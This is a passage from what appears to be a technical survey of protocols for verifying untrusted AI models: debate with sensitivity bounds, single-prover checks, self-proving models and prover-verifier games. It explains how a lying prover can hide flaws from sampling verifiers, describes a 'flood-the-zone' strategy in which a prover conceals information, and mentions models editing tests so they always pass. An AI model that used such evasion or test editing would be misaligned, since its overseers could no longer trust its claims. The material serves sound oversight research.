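4. The t's in B therefore add up to at least 1. All the t's together add up to at most ρ, because she passed Bob's check. So he picks a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.
5. If he does, Alice has to defend a wrong answer one level further down, and the argument starts again from step 1.

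After d levels, Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, either by failing a check on the way or by reaching the human judge with a wrong answer. Adapting to Bob's earlier choices does not help her, because step 4 holds after any history. Bob never uses the set B and may not know what is in it, so an obfuscated argument is no safer for Alice than any other lie of the same sensitivity.

Suppose a debate has ten levels, with three subclaims per step and ρ = 2, and Alice reports a two-to-one vote each time. The outvoted subclaim at each step cannot have changed the result by itself, so Bob never picks it. He can therefore reach only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 final claims in the full tree, and he catches a lie with probability at least 1/1,024.

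In a case this small, checking every claim takes less work than sampling. People could judge all 1,024 of those claims and be certain, whereas a 95% chance of catching the lie takes about 3,070 random runs. Sampling takes less work when a lie needs many errors at once. With 66 papers out of 99 at each of ten levels, a check that leaves no doubt has to cover 50 subclaims per step, or about 10¹⁷ final claims. Each random run has about a 1 in 780,000 chance of catching a lie, so a 95% chance takes around 2.3 million runs. That is still a lot of human judgement for one question, but a tiny share of the tree.

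### A liar wins most of the time

In the small example, an Alice whose argument contains a single well-hidden flaw wins 1,023 runs out of 1,024, and an honest Alice wins all of them. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, lying lowers her average score by less than 0.001 per debate, and in most debates she gets the same score as she would by being honest.

Li and colleagues deal with this by repeating the protocol. For questions of length n, about ρ^d log n runs make the chance of missing a lie polynomially small in n. They describe a trade-off in which permitting more sensitive arguments requires more computation to verify them.

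Training depends on how often a learner sees a lie fail. With the new protocol, this may happen only once in ρ^d debates, so the training signal is about as weak as in prover–estimator debate. A large enough penalty for losing would make lying unprofitable on average, but it would not make the lie fail more often. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 1,023 times the reward for winning, and the learner would still see the lie fail only about once in a thousand debates.

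Repetition also leaves an honest Alice little room for error. Suppose she mispredicts the person's final judgement in one run out of 1,000. Over 3,070 runs, she has about a 95% chance of losing at least once, the same as a liar with one hidden flaw. Counting losses does not separate them either, because both lose at nearly the same rate. For the verdict to distinguish them, her error rate per run must be well below 1/ρ^d, which becomes harder to achieve with every level. The completeness theorem avoids this problem by assuming that she makes no errors.

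### One Bob for every Alice

Theorem 4.2 holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier guarantee was an average over questions. If Alice lies only on the 2% of questions that are dangerous, her minimum chance of losing on each of them is the same as if she lied on every question.

Bob's strategy also no longer depends on Alice's. He calculates his odds from the rule and the answers he sees, so he doesn't have to run a copy of her or share her heuristics. He also no longer needs the enormous circuit that the earlier proof allowed him.

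The dual program may still be hard to solve. It has one constraint for each sensitive block, and 99 subclaims can form up to 2⁹⁹ blocks. Symmetry gives the answer immediately for a majority vote, but not for an arbitrary rule. Theorem 4.2 sets no limit on Bob's running time. In practice, the parties would need to agree on simple rules, and Li and colleagues assume that they do.

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Alice this is true in every run, because honest play wins against every possible Bob if she can meet the conditions for completeness. For Bob it requires repetition. In one run, a Bob who happened to know where the flaw was would go straight to it and do far better than 1 in 1,024. Only after many runs does the prescribed sampling win so reliably against any lie that he has almost nothing to gain by deviating. Li and colleagues expect dominant-strategy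 equilibria to be much more stable and tractable in training than Stackelberg equilibria, but their paper contains no experiments.

### What Alice still has to know

An honest Alice is certain to win if she can find a tree of subclaims in which she can work out each split in reasonable time, she can answer every subclaim correctly, and the sensitivity at each split is at most ρ. If a split takes her time T_D and an answer takes time T, her total time is proportional to d(T_D + qT), because she follows only the branch that Bob picks.

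The requirement to answer subclaims can fail when the sensitivity is low. For example, Alice truthfully claims that the number x, which has two secret prime factors, is composite. She splits this claim into ten subclaims, each of the form "this range contains a factor". One true subclaim is enough, so ρ = 1 if she names the range with the smaller factor. But she knows that x is composite only from the Miller–Rabin test and can't tell which range contains the factor without factoring x, so she has to build her argument on the test instead.

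If x is prime, Alice can answer all ten subclaims, since no range contains a factor, but all ten answers must be right, so ρ = 10. Over the 300 or so levels of that tree, the chance of catching a false claim of primality could be as low as 1 in 10³⁰⁰. With a reasonable limit on ρ, Bob rejects the argument even when Alice is honest.

### Why no protocol can beat ρ^d

The lower bound applies to a single checker that combines the judge and an honest Bob. The checker sees the whole tree of subclaims, may question Alice for as long as it likes, and may ask the oracle up to m questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers. This checker can do at least as much as the judge and Bob can in a real debate, so anything impossible for it is also impossible for them.

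Suppose that every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the correct answers. Theorem 5.1 states that for any such checker there is another oracle, and so another possible human judge, under which the correct answer to the main question is the opposite one, while the checker's probability of accepting changes by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε under both oracles therefore needs

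m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

queries. For ρ = 2, ten levels and ε = 5%, that is at least 922, close to the 1,024 judgements that settle the example completely.

In that example, suppose that the vote is two to one at every split. There are then 1,024 final judgements that would each overturn the main answer if changed alone. At least one of them has less than a 10% chance of being queried by a checker that makes 100 queries. If the oracle's answer changes there and Alice sends the same messages as before, the checker will probably not detect the change. This is the same argument as for the single prover, but with 1,024 possible places for the change instead of 10¹⁵.

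In general, it may take several changed judgements to overturn the main answer, so the proof has to find a whole block that the checker rarely samples. If a sensitive block B is picked at random with probability w_B/ρ, each subclaim is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ. The block therefore receives, on average, at most a 1/ρ share of the checker's sampling, and at least one block must receive no more than this average. The proof chooses such a block of subclaims at the top split, then repeats the choice inside each subclaim down to the final judgements. Each level multiplies the checker's share by at most 1/ρ, which leaves at most 1/ρ^d after d levels.

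The mathematics behind this was partly known. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* studied how many randomly chosen positions of a hidden string a verifier must read to check an untrusted claim about the whole string. Up to a constant factor, this number is the fractional block sensitivity. The paper also reports an observation by Raz and colleagues that further rounds with the prover, however many, do not change this number. Li and colleagues note that their bound also follows from the work of Gilmer and colleagues if the final judgements are independent. Li and colleagues add a version for debate, with an explicit limit on what m queries can achieve.

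The bound is instance-wise, meaning that it applies to each particular tree and not just to the worst one. It requires each final claim to correspond to a different judge query. If all the branches of an AND end in the same query, one answer settles them all, however sensitive the AND looks. The bound is also irrelevant when the claim can be settled without the judge's answers. For example, the tree of ranges for x has ρ^d = 10³⁰⁰, but the Miller–Rabin test settles the claim quickly because arithmetic is not a black box whose answers could have been different.

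Not all of the ρ^d queries have to go to people, because the count includes Bob's own. Li and colleagues point out that doubly efficient debate could reduce the judge's share to one question, but the debaters would then have to do work proportional to q^d, which is usually infeasible.

### Two assumptions to relax

Li and colleagues see two possible ways past the barrier. First, the lower bound assumes that Alice can use any strategy and has unlimited computing power, but a real Alice has limits. Second, Bob may be able to solve the same problems as Alice, but in the new protocol he only samples. A protocol that used Bob's ability might exploit what Alice cannot compute, though they do not propose one.

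The other assumption is that the judge is a black box. Protocols become much stronger when the verifier can work with the code behind the answers, as IP = PSPACE shows, and Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols also gain from extra structure in the oracle. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement in this way. A weaker assumption might be enough, such as a known regularity in how people's answers to related questions fit together. The lower-bound proof depends on changing the answers in one block without changing any others, but people who changed their minds about one paper would often change them about similar papers too.

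## Can one untrusted model be checked without an opponent?

Debate needs a second model to challenge the first one's claims. Chen and colleagues object that this works only if the two models have equal abilities and good reason to argue against each other, and if one of them is truthful. They say these conditions may not be realistic. Two copies of one model have equal abilities, but whatever leads one to lie may lead the other to leave the lie unchallenged.

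None of this would matter with a single prover, but for almost every oracle some claims have no single-prover proof. The counterexample by Chang and colleagues involved 2⁵⁰ strings, far too many for any real prover. One prover may still be enough for smaller computations, which an AI system can finish and people could repeat in full at great expense.

### When every answer matters

Suppose a program passes a contract only if a lawyer approves all 10,000 of its passages, and she would reject only passage 6,214. An AI system claims that the contract passes and behaves as if she approved every passage. As in Chang and colleagues' argument, the verifier can detect the false claim only by asking her about passage 6,214. If it asks about 500 passages chosen at random, it misses that passage 95% of the time. To catch it with 95% probability, the verifier has to ask about 9,500.

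Limiting the prover's computing power does not help, because this lie takes no more work than an honest proof. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves a general result of this kind about succinct arguments, which are protocols that let a verifier check a computation with much less work than the computation itself takes. No succinct argument covers all computations that query a random oracle, even if the two sides interact and the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing time.

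In doubly efficient debate, the verifier can settle the same contract by asking the lawyer one question, because an honest opponent names passage 6,214. Without the opponent, the verifier can save work only if the program or the oracle has a helpful property. Chen and colleagues found protocols for programs that tolerate a few wrong answers and for oracles whose answers follow a polynomial.

### Programs that tolerate wrong answers

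A program that asks ℓ questions is ε-robust if its output stays the same, on every input, whenever an adversary changes at most εℓ of the answers. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the adversary can change some early answers, let the program compute its later questions from them, and then change some of the later answers too. The adversary can change at most εℓ answers in total.

For example, a company wants to know whether most of 10,000 customer complaints concern safety. A model labels them all and claims that most do, but people would put only 4,900 in that category. To reach a majority of 5,001, the model has to mislabel at least 101 complaints, just over 1%. If the verifier picks labels at random and compares them with people's judgements, the chance that 500 checks all miss is about

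0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066,

so it catches the lie with a probability of about 99.3%. The number of checks depends on ε but not on ℓ. If there were a million complaints and the model had to mislabel 1% of them, 500 checks would do just as well.

The guarantee depends on the margin. If people would put 4,990 complaints in the safety category, 11 false labels are enough for a majority, and 500 checks catch the lie only about 42% of the time. The soundness theorem does not apply because the majority rule is not 1%-robust on that input. Nobody checks the robustness assumption in the single-prover protocols, and if it is false, the verifier may accept a false claim. The assumption is therefore riskier here than in prover–estimator debate or Li and colleagues' protocol, where a fragile argument can make an honest Alice lose the debate but does not help a liar.

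For a simple vote, the verifier can create the margin itself by requiring at least 5,101 safety labels. If the true count is 5,000 or less, at least 101 of those labels must be false. However, the verifier will also reject true claims with a count between 5,001 and 5,100.

### Why random checks are not enough

Random checks work only if the prover has settled on all its answers before it learns where the verifier will look. Reading the prover's whole record would take too long, so the verifier also needs a faster way to confirm that the program would have asked the recorded questions and that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.

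When the input alone determines the questions, as with the complaints, Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity. In this kind of proof, the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list, and has to reject only if the list differs in many places from every acceptable list. Robustness is what makes this weaker guarantee sufficient. If the claim is false, the true list of answers leads to "no", and so does every list that differs from it in at most 1% of places. The true list is therefore far from every list that leads to "yes". The protocol has three steps:

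1. The prover and the verifier run the proof of proximity on the list of questions and true answers. At the end, the verifier decides which entries it needs to read.
2. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts each question to a person and rejects if any answer differs from the prover's.
3. With an ordinary interactive proof, the prover shows that the program asks exactly these questions on this input.

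The prover never has to send the whole list, because the input and people's opinions already determine it.

The last step fails if later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the program takes the safety complaints in order and asks, for each neighbouring pair, whether both describe the same defect. Changing one label can shift all the pairs after it. To confirm that pair 17 contains the right complaints, the verifier would need people's labels for many complaints, and an ordinary interactive proof can't supply them.

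The verifier could try to repair this with a further proof of proximity about the labels, but that proof shows only that the pairs it inspected follow from *some* nearly correct list of labels. More than 10²⁴¹ lists differ from the true one in exactly 100 of 10,000 places, and the prover can choose among them after it sees which pairs the verifier wants to inspect. The 99.3% figure applies to a single record that the prover cannot change. A prover with so many records to choose from may find one with no visible errors in any of the 500 places inspected.

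Chen and colleagues solve this by having the prover send a checksum of each list at the start. For the four labels 1, 0, 1, 1, the checksum could be their sum, 3, together with the sum of the positions of the 1s, 1 + 3 + 4 = 8.

| Labels | Sum | Sum of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 (true) | 3 | 8 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |

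These are all the lists with at most one error, and no two have the same checksum. A prover that sends (2, 5) can still lie about the third label, but it cannot switch to another lie. The sum alone would not be enough, because three of the lists have a sum of 2. For longer lists, the protocol uses checksums from Reed–Solomon error-correcting codes. Allowing for 100 errors takes a checksum of 200 numbers. The method uses no cryptography, so it also works against a prover with unlimited computing power.

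If the program asks its questions in d stages, the protocol works backwards from the final output. It uses one proof of proximity for the output and one for the questions in each stage, from the last back to the second. Each of these proofs also confirms the checksums. The first stage's questions depend only on the input, so an ordinary interactive proof covers them. The checksums allow only one nearly correct record of the first stage, which determines the questions in the second, and the same reasoning applies to each later stage. Each stage may add errors in at most a fraction ε/d of all the answers, so the total is at most ε, which the program tolerates.

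### Fewer questions, with cryptography

If the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing time, the prover can commit to its whole record with a hash tree, which produces a short fingerprint of the record. The prover can later reveal any entry along with a short proof that the entry matches the fingerprint. To change an entry after committing, it would have to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. The prover also gives a succinct argument that it knows a complete record matching the fingerprint, in which every question follows from the earlier answers and the output is "yes". Only the answers can then be false, and random checks are enough to test them.

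Chen and colleagues set the number of checks at 2/ε, or 200 for ε = 1%. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 1/e², about 13.5%. The theorem gives a looser bound of 1/2. The verifier can lower the error by repeating the protocol or checking more entries.

If the oracle computes a low-degree polynomial, one question is enough, and the program need not be robust. The prover constructs a polynomial G whose value at i is the program's i-th question, and a polynomial F that gives the oracle's answer to G(z) at every point z. It commits to both and proves that the program accepts when F supplies the answers. The verifier picks a random point u, learns G(u) and F(u), and checks that the oracle answers G(u) with F(u). If any answer supplied to the program is false, F differs from the true polynomial, and the two can agree at only a small fraction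 of points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible values of u, the chance of picking such a point is below one in 10³⁰.

The table shows what each protocol requires. The probability of accepting a false claim is at most 2^(−σ) in the first two rows, 1/2 in the third and negligible in the last. D is the length of the program's longest chain of dependent steps, n is the length of the input, and "about" means up to logarithmic factors.

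| Setting | Soundness | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust program, questions known in advance | statistical (any prover) | O(σ/ε) | about D |
| ε-robust program, questions in d stages | statistical (any prover) | about σd/ε | about dD |
| ε-robust program, questions in any number of stages | computational (polynomial-time provers) | O(1/ε) | O(1) |
| Any polynomial-size program, low-degree oracle | computational (polynomial-time provers) | 1 | O(log n) |

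In the first two protocols, the verifier's own computing time still grows in proportion to εℓD. This hardly matters if computing time is much easier to get than human answers.

### Does human judgement meet either condition?

Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues with stability, Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when people make mistakes. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust by adding redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority opinion of several people.

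This works for the complaints but not for the contract, which has 1,000 passages with 25 votes on each. Changing 13 of those 25,000 votes can overturn the result. With more voters per passage, the adversary has to change more votes, but the total grows just as fast, so the share stays at about 1 in 2,000. Catching so small a share of false answers with 99.3% probability takes about 10,000 checks, ten times as many as it takes to ask about every passage once.

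Overlapping questions would make the contract robust. The program could pick many random halves of the contract and ask whether each contains an unfair passage. One unfair passage would then change about half of the answers. But someone would have to read 500 passages to answer each question, so asking fewer questions would require far more reading. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea of redundancy into a general model and which realistic tasks are robust. They report no experiments.

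An honest prover may also struggle to pass the checks, because it has to predict what people will say. If 1% of its answers are wrong, 500 checks will find at least one error 99.3% of the time, and the verifier will reject the claim as it would a lie. The published protocols reject after a single mismatch, but the hash-tree protocol could allow some errors if the program is robust enough. Suppose the program tolerates 5% false answers and the verifier accepts up to 13 mismatches in 500 checks. An honest prover with a 1% error rate then passes more than 99.9% of the time, and a liar with more than 5% false answers passes less than 1% of the time.

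Human judgement does not meet the low-degree condition in any known sense. The verifier asks only for G(u), and u usually corresponds to no real question, like the contract (5,7) where sum-check failed. The condition suits a database better, because a trusted computer can calculate the polynomial's value at any point from the stored entries. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. A model that imitated people well might have enough structure to meet the condition, but the proof would then be about the model's verdict, which may differ from the verdict people would give.

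For both kinds of oracle, the verifier must have the program in advance. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can write down how to perform the task. Li and colleagues' debate is more flexible here because Alice proposes the subclaims as she goes. Li and colleagues also show that ε-robustness implies a fractional block sensitivity of at most O(1/ε), so ε-robustness is a special case of the condition they use at each step.

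### Models that prove their own answers

No oracle is needed when a program can check the claim by itself. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier that people wrote and analysed beforehand. The work appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

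Training changes the prover but never the verifier V, so soundness keeps its standard form. Completeness holds only on average, because a trained model may fail to find a proof that an ideal prover would find. Amit and colleagues call a model P β-self-proving if

Pr[V accepts P's answer y to x] ≥ β,

where the probability is also over inputs x from some distribution. Such a model is correct on at least a share β − s of those inputs, since V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

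A model that is 99.8% accurate gets about one answer in 500 wrong, and the average doesn't show which one. The verifier checks each answer and rejects a wrong one with high probability, whether the model made an honest mistake or tried to deceive.

In their experiment, small transformers with 6.3 million parameters learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the proof consists of the numbers 4 and −5, because

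4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18.

A verifier only has to confirm this equation and check that 18 divides both numbers. Every common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 18. No false answer can pass both checks, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 36 fails because it does not divide 198, and 6 fails because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

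The team compared several training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates proofs that the verifier accepts. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs and learns from those that pass. The second method requires a model that already succeeds some of the time, so the team used transcript learning first. They also trained models on annotated transcripts, which include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find such a proof.

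| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The paper's text describes a rise from 40% to 79.3% with verifier feedback, but the size of the gain is somewhat unclear. The improvement took four million training iterations, while the annotated model reached 96% in 100,000. The annotated models also proved more answers than they could have by only copying the number of steps in their training examples, so they had learned something beyond those steps.

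For some of these models, a rejection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejects about 40% of answers, including all the wrong ones. Only 1.2% of all answers are wrong, so about 97% of the rejected ones are correct. For the annotated model, the verifier also rejects every wrong answer, and about a third of the answers it rejects are wrong.

Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning succeeds with enough examples, and that the number required grows with the square of the proof's length. Their theorem assumes a smooth, single-peaked training problem, which neural networks generally don't have. They have no such theorem for verifier feedback. Each task also needs its own verifier and, with the present methods, its own model.

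They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their verifier feedback. Its use shows that the training method works at scale, but it does not automatically provide the guarantee. According to Li and colleagues, the rewards come from numerical solutions, machine-checkable proofs or tests for computer code. A wrong program may pass every test, and a stored solution cannot be used to check the answer to a new question after training. Soundness also does not cover a model that can edit its verifier. Li and colleagues add that models often cheat in slightly misconfigured environments, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass.

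### Proof checkers and the meaning of a statement

Formal proof checkers avoid the weakness of tests. Amit and colleagues classify models that write proofs for checkers such as Lean, Coq and Metamath as self-proving. Li and colleagues list automatically verifiable proofs among the training signals behind recent progress in AI, so such checkers are already part of ordinary training.

A proof checker is deterministic and does not interact with the prover. If its rules are consistent and its code has no errors, it never accepts a proof of a false formal statement, however capable or dishonest the prover is. Unlike the verifier in sum-check, it has to read the whole proof, but because it is a machine, it can read very long ones. Completeness again depends on the model, which may fail to find a proof that exists.

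The weak point is the translation from ordinary language into a formal statement. Suppose a bank asks a model to prove that its software never lets a customer overdraw an account. The model formalizes this as the claim that for all natural numbers b and w, the balance b minus the withdrawal w is at least zero. Lean accepts the proof because its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The theorem is true, but the software could still let a customer with 3 dollars withdraw 5.

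Honest authors can leave a similar gap, as with the joint coin toss that the Lean proof for doubly efficient debate does not cover.

People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but they can skip the proof, which may be thousands of times longer. The statement is more likely to differ from what people meant if the untrusted model also writes it, because the model can pick a version that is easy to prove and looks right. People have to judge whether a formal statement captures what someone meant, and for a claim such as "this contract is fair", nobody knows how to write the formal statement.

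## What happens to soundness when the verifier is trained?

In all the protocols so far, people wrote the verifier's program or its rules before any training began. The same is true of self-proving models, where only the prover learns. For many tasks, such as checking whether code does what a plain-English description asks, nobody knows how to write the verifier, so researchers train a neural network instead. A proof of soundness relies on the verifier's rules, and nobody knows what rules a trained network follows. Unless someone proves more about the network, its soundness has to be measured.

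Suppose a trained verifier rejects all 1,000 false claims that one prover defends in a test. With 95% confidence, it accepts fewer than 0.3% of that prover's false claims, provided that later claims come from the same source as the test claims. This bound doesn't apply to a different prover, or to the same prover after more training, and it holds only on average over claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sorts earlier work by whether each guarantee bounds false acceptance for every prover strategy or only an average error over tasks.

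### A game in which the order of play matters

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed letting two networks find a proof protocol that nobody has designed. Both receive a yes/no question x with the correct answer y. The prover sends one message z, and the verifier then states the probability that the answer is yes. Their losses, which each tries to make small, are

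verifier: −log Pr[y | x, z],  prover: −log Pr[yes | x, z].

The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. Their incentives therefore conflict only when the correct answer is no. The hope is that training will produce a verifier that is both complete and sound.

Whether an equilibrium of the game has this property depends on when each side chooses its strategy (the weights of its network) and when the question becomes known. Anil and colleagues analyzed all eight possible orders.

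| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier knows the question before it chooses (four orders) | It picks "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right this time, and checks nothing |
| Prover, verifier, question | The prover hides all information |
| Both at once, then the question | Sound equilibria exist, but so do equilibria in which the verifier ignores the prover |
| Verifier first, then prover and question in either order | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |

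A small example from their proofs shows what goes wrong when the prover chooses first. The verifier must decide whether a hidden bit is 1, and it sees only the prover's message. The prover can either reveal the bit or hide it by always sending "2". The verifier can either check, which means saying yes only to the message "1", or ignore the message and give each answer a probability of 50%. Some losses in the original version are infinite, so this version caps a checking verifier's confidence at 99%. The table gives the average losses in bits, with the verifier's first.

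| | Prover reveals | Prover hides |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | 0.01, 3.33 | 3.33, 6.64 |
| Verifier ignores | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the prover commits to revealing, the verifier replies by checking, and the prover loses 3.33. If it commits to hiding, the verifier can do no better than ignore it, and the prover loses only 1. So the prover hides, and the verifier is right half the time, as it would be without a prover. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that people give up on finding the truth.

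If the verifier commits first, it chooses between a loss of 0.01 and a loss of 1. Once it has committed to checking, the prover's loss is 3.33 if it reveals and 6.64 if it hides, so the prover reveals. When both choose at once, "check, reveal" is an equilibrium, but so is "ignore, hide", because neither side gains by switching alone.

The general proof covers a verifier that moves first, as in the definition of soundness. It assumes that the verifier can choose a perfect strategy, one that is complete and sound without any error. The prover's best reply to that strategy is to send valid proofs, which brings the verifier's loss to zero. Any other strategy leaves the verifier with a positive loss on some question, so an imperfect verifier cannot be part of an equilibrium.

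The theorem describes where training should end. It assumes that the verifier network can represent a perfect verifier and that the prover finds its best reply. For the hidden-bit game, Anil and colleagues also proved that gradient descent reaches the good protocol when both networks learn simultaneously, but reaches the hiding strategy when the prover leads. They have no such proof for larger tasks, and they warn that a system deployed before it reaches an equilibrium might behave unexpectedly.

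### Attacking a frozen verifier

High accuracy during training does not show that a verifier has learned to check anything. It may rely on a "tell", a quirk in the prover's messages that happens to accompany false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further against it, and they used a numerical optimiser to adjust the message directly, without the prover, until the verifier was as likely as possible to accept.

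Their first task was the hidden-bit game with 16 possible messages. The second, FindThePlus, used images of 10 × 10 red and blue pixels, each containing one plus sign. The prover had to convince the verifier that the plus sign was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image, and the prover could use its message, a list of 32 numbers, to direct the verifier where to look. For comparison, the team trained other verifiers with a cooperative prover that always argued for the right answer.

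| Task | Prover during training | False claims rejected: retrained prover | False claims rejected: optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit | argues for yes | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden bit | cooperative | 0% | 0% |
| FindThePlus | argues for yes | 100% | 99% |
| FindThePlus | cooperative | 0% | 0% |

All four verifiers accepted every true claim. A verifier that had been shown only honest messages also accepted every false claim, so its specificity, the share of false claims rejected, was zero. The published tables label this measure "precision", but the captions also call it specificity, which fits the results because a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have zero precision.

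The 99% figure is favourable because it comes from the best of four training runs, at the moment when the verifier did best against optimised messages. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that there may be false proofs that the verifier would accept but that are difficult to find. In the hidden-bit game, anyone can prove that there are none by trying all 16 messages, but there are too many possible lists of 32 numbers to try them all.

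### Average loss and the worst case

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) puts this game and several others into one framework. It describes each protocol by who may send messages to whom, in what order, and what each player gains. The protocols differ in what an ideal verifier could decide with an ideal prover.

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Class of problems |
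|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | one | one message, then a verdict | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | a helper and an adversary | one message, then a verdict | MA |
| Debate | two opponents | many messages | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | one | many messages | PSPACE |
| The same with two provers | two partners, questioned separately | many messages | NEXP |

They also add versions in which the verifier learns only the answer. The classes in the last column apply to idealised machines, and a network of fixed size may be far less capable.

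The original theorem covers only verifiers that never err, and a protocol with no soundness error cannot go beyond NP. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that the link between equilibrium and soundness no longer holds once the verifier may err. In their counterexample, a verifier accepts every true claim and accepts false ones with probability at most 5/8, which makes it valid in their sense because the two error probabilities sum to less than 1. The prover and verifier are still not in equilibrium, because on one false claim the prover can raise its chance of acceptance from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending a different message. Their printed argument that an equilibrium can also be unsound contains a slip, because the prover in it sends a message that the verifier sometimes rejects when it could send one that the verifier always accepts.

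Training a verifier to minimise average error can favour one that accepts every faulty program. Suppose a verifier reviews 1,000 programs, of which 990 are correct. If it accepts everything, its average error is 1%. If it instead runs a check that, whatever the prover writes, accepts each correct program with probability 0.6 and each faulty one with probability at most 0.1, its average error is almost 40%.

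Hammond and Adam-Day's protocol replaces the average with the worst case. The verifier's loss is its error on the hardest true claim plus its error on the hardest false one. In the example, accepting everything now gives a loss of 0 + 1 = 1, and the check gives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The prover's loss is the verifier's error on the hardest true claim minus its error on the hardest false one. Their main theorem is that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has a similar theorem for a variant in which a fixed model solves the problem and the prover only translates that solution into a checkable form.

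These theorems do not show how to minimise the worst-case loss in practice. This is hard because computing that loss requires knowing the hardest false claim and the most convincing lie about it, while a training set contains only samples. Hammond and Adam-Day discuss two ways to get around this problem.

Training the verifier to minimize average loss is enough for soundness if the problem is sufficiently regular. In the paper's example, similar inputs produce similar losses and the samples leave no region of the input space empty. If a million equally likely small regions cover the space, the paper's bound requires about 17 million samples for a 95% chance of hitting every region. Inputs with six coordinates, each divided into ten intervals, give a million regions, but inputs with 100 coordinates give 10¹⁰⁰. Code also violates the assumption that similar inputs produce similar losses. The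 median bug in the paper's own dataset changes only seven characters, so a verifier that overlooks it with full confidence goes from right to wrong within seven edits.

The other way is to add an adversary that picks the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this three-player game has the same equilibria for prover and verifier as the worst-case game. The proof assumes the adversary can produce any input and always finds the worst one. In practice, somebody would also have to know the right answer for each input the adversary produces.

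### What the trained verifiers achieved

Hammond and Adam-Day used neither the adversary nor a direct method for finding Stackelberg equilibria in their experiments. They acknowledge that this leaves a gap between their results and their theory.

In the first experiment, a verifier had to decide whether two small graphs were the same up to relabelling. The dataset contained 10,000 pairs, and the prover had a deeper neural network than the verifier so that the verifier could not reach full accuracy alone. With a single prover and many messages, verifiers learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement, which Hammond and Adam-Day attribute mainly to the task having a simple solution, in which the verifier picks a random vertex in one graph and asks the prover for the matching vertex in the other. The verifier cannot ask anything in Anil and colleagues'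 game, and this solution is harder to learn with two provers.

The second experiment used 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct solution and one into which a language model inserted a subtle bug. GPT-4o played the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini played the verifier, and the team fine-tuned both for eight rounds on exchanges that earned a reward. All protocols were modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone, and the two forms of neural interactive proof gained the most, around 11% in accuracy. Both models date from 2024, so these numbers are now of historical interest.

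Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline. The lone verifier had come to reject nearly everything because it was trained only on cases it had already judged correctly. When the team replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels during training, its accuracy rose substantially, while the accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little.

Hammond and Adam-Day measured worst-case performance by running each test case ten times and counting the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did much better than the verifier alone, and the version with two partner provers did best. Training with true labels improved this measure for every protocol, including debate. But the test used only the provers from training, with no search for more deceptive ones. The measure also misses many bad cases, since a verifier that gets a case wrong 95% of the time has a 40% chance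 of getting it right at least once in ten runs, which keeps the case from being counted. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods, in their present form, should not be taken to guarantee safety.

### Measuring a verifier with Merlin and Morgana

Merlin–Arthur classifiers have a bound that relies on measured errors rather than a perfect equilibrium. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues designed them to explain the decisions of image classifiers (*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, 2022). A prover called Merlin shows the verifier, Arthur, a small part of an image, and Arthur names the class. The part Merlin selects is supposed to be the reason for the decision.

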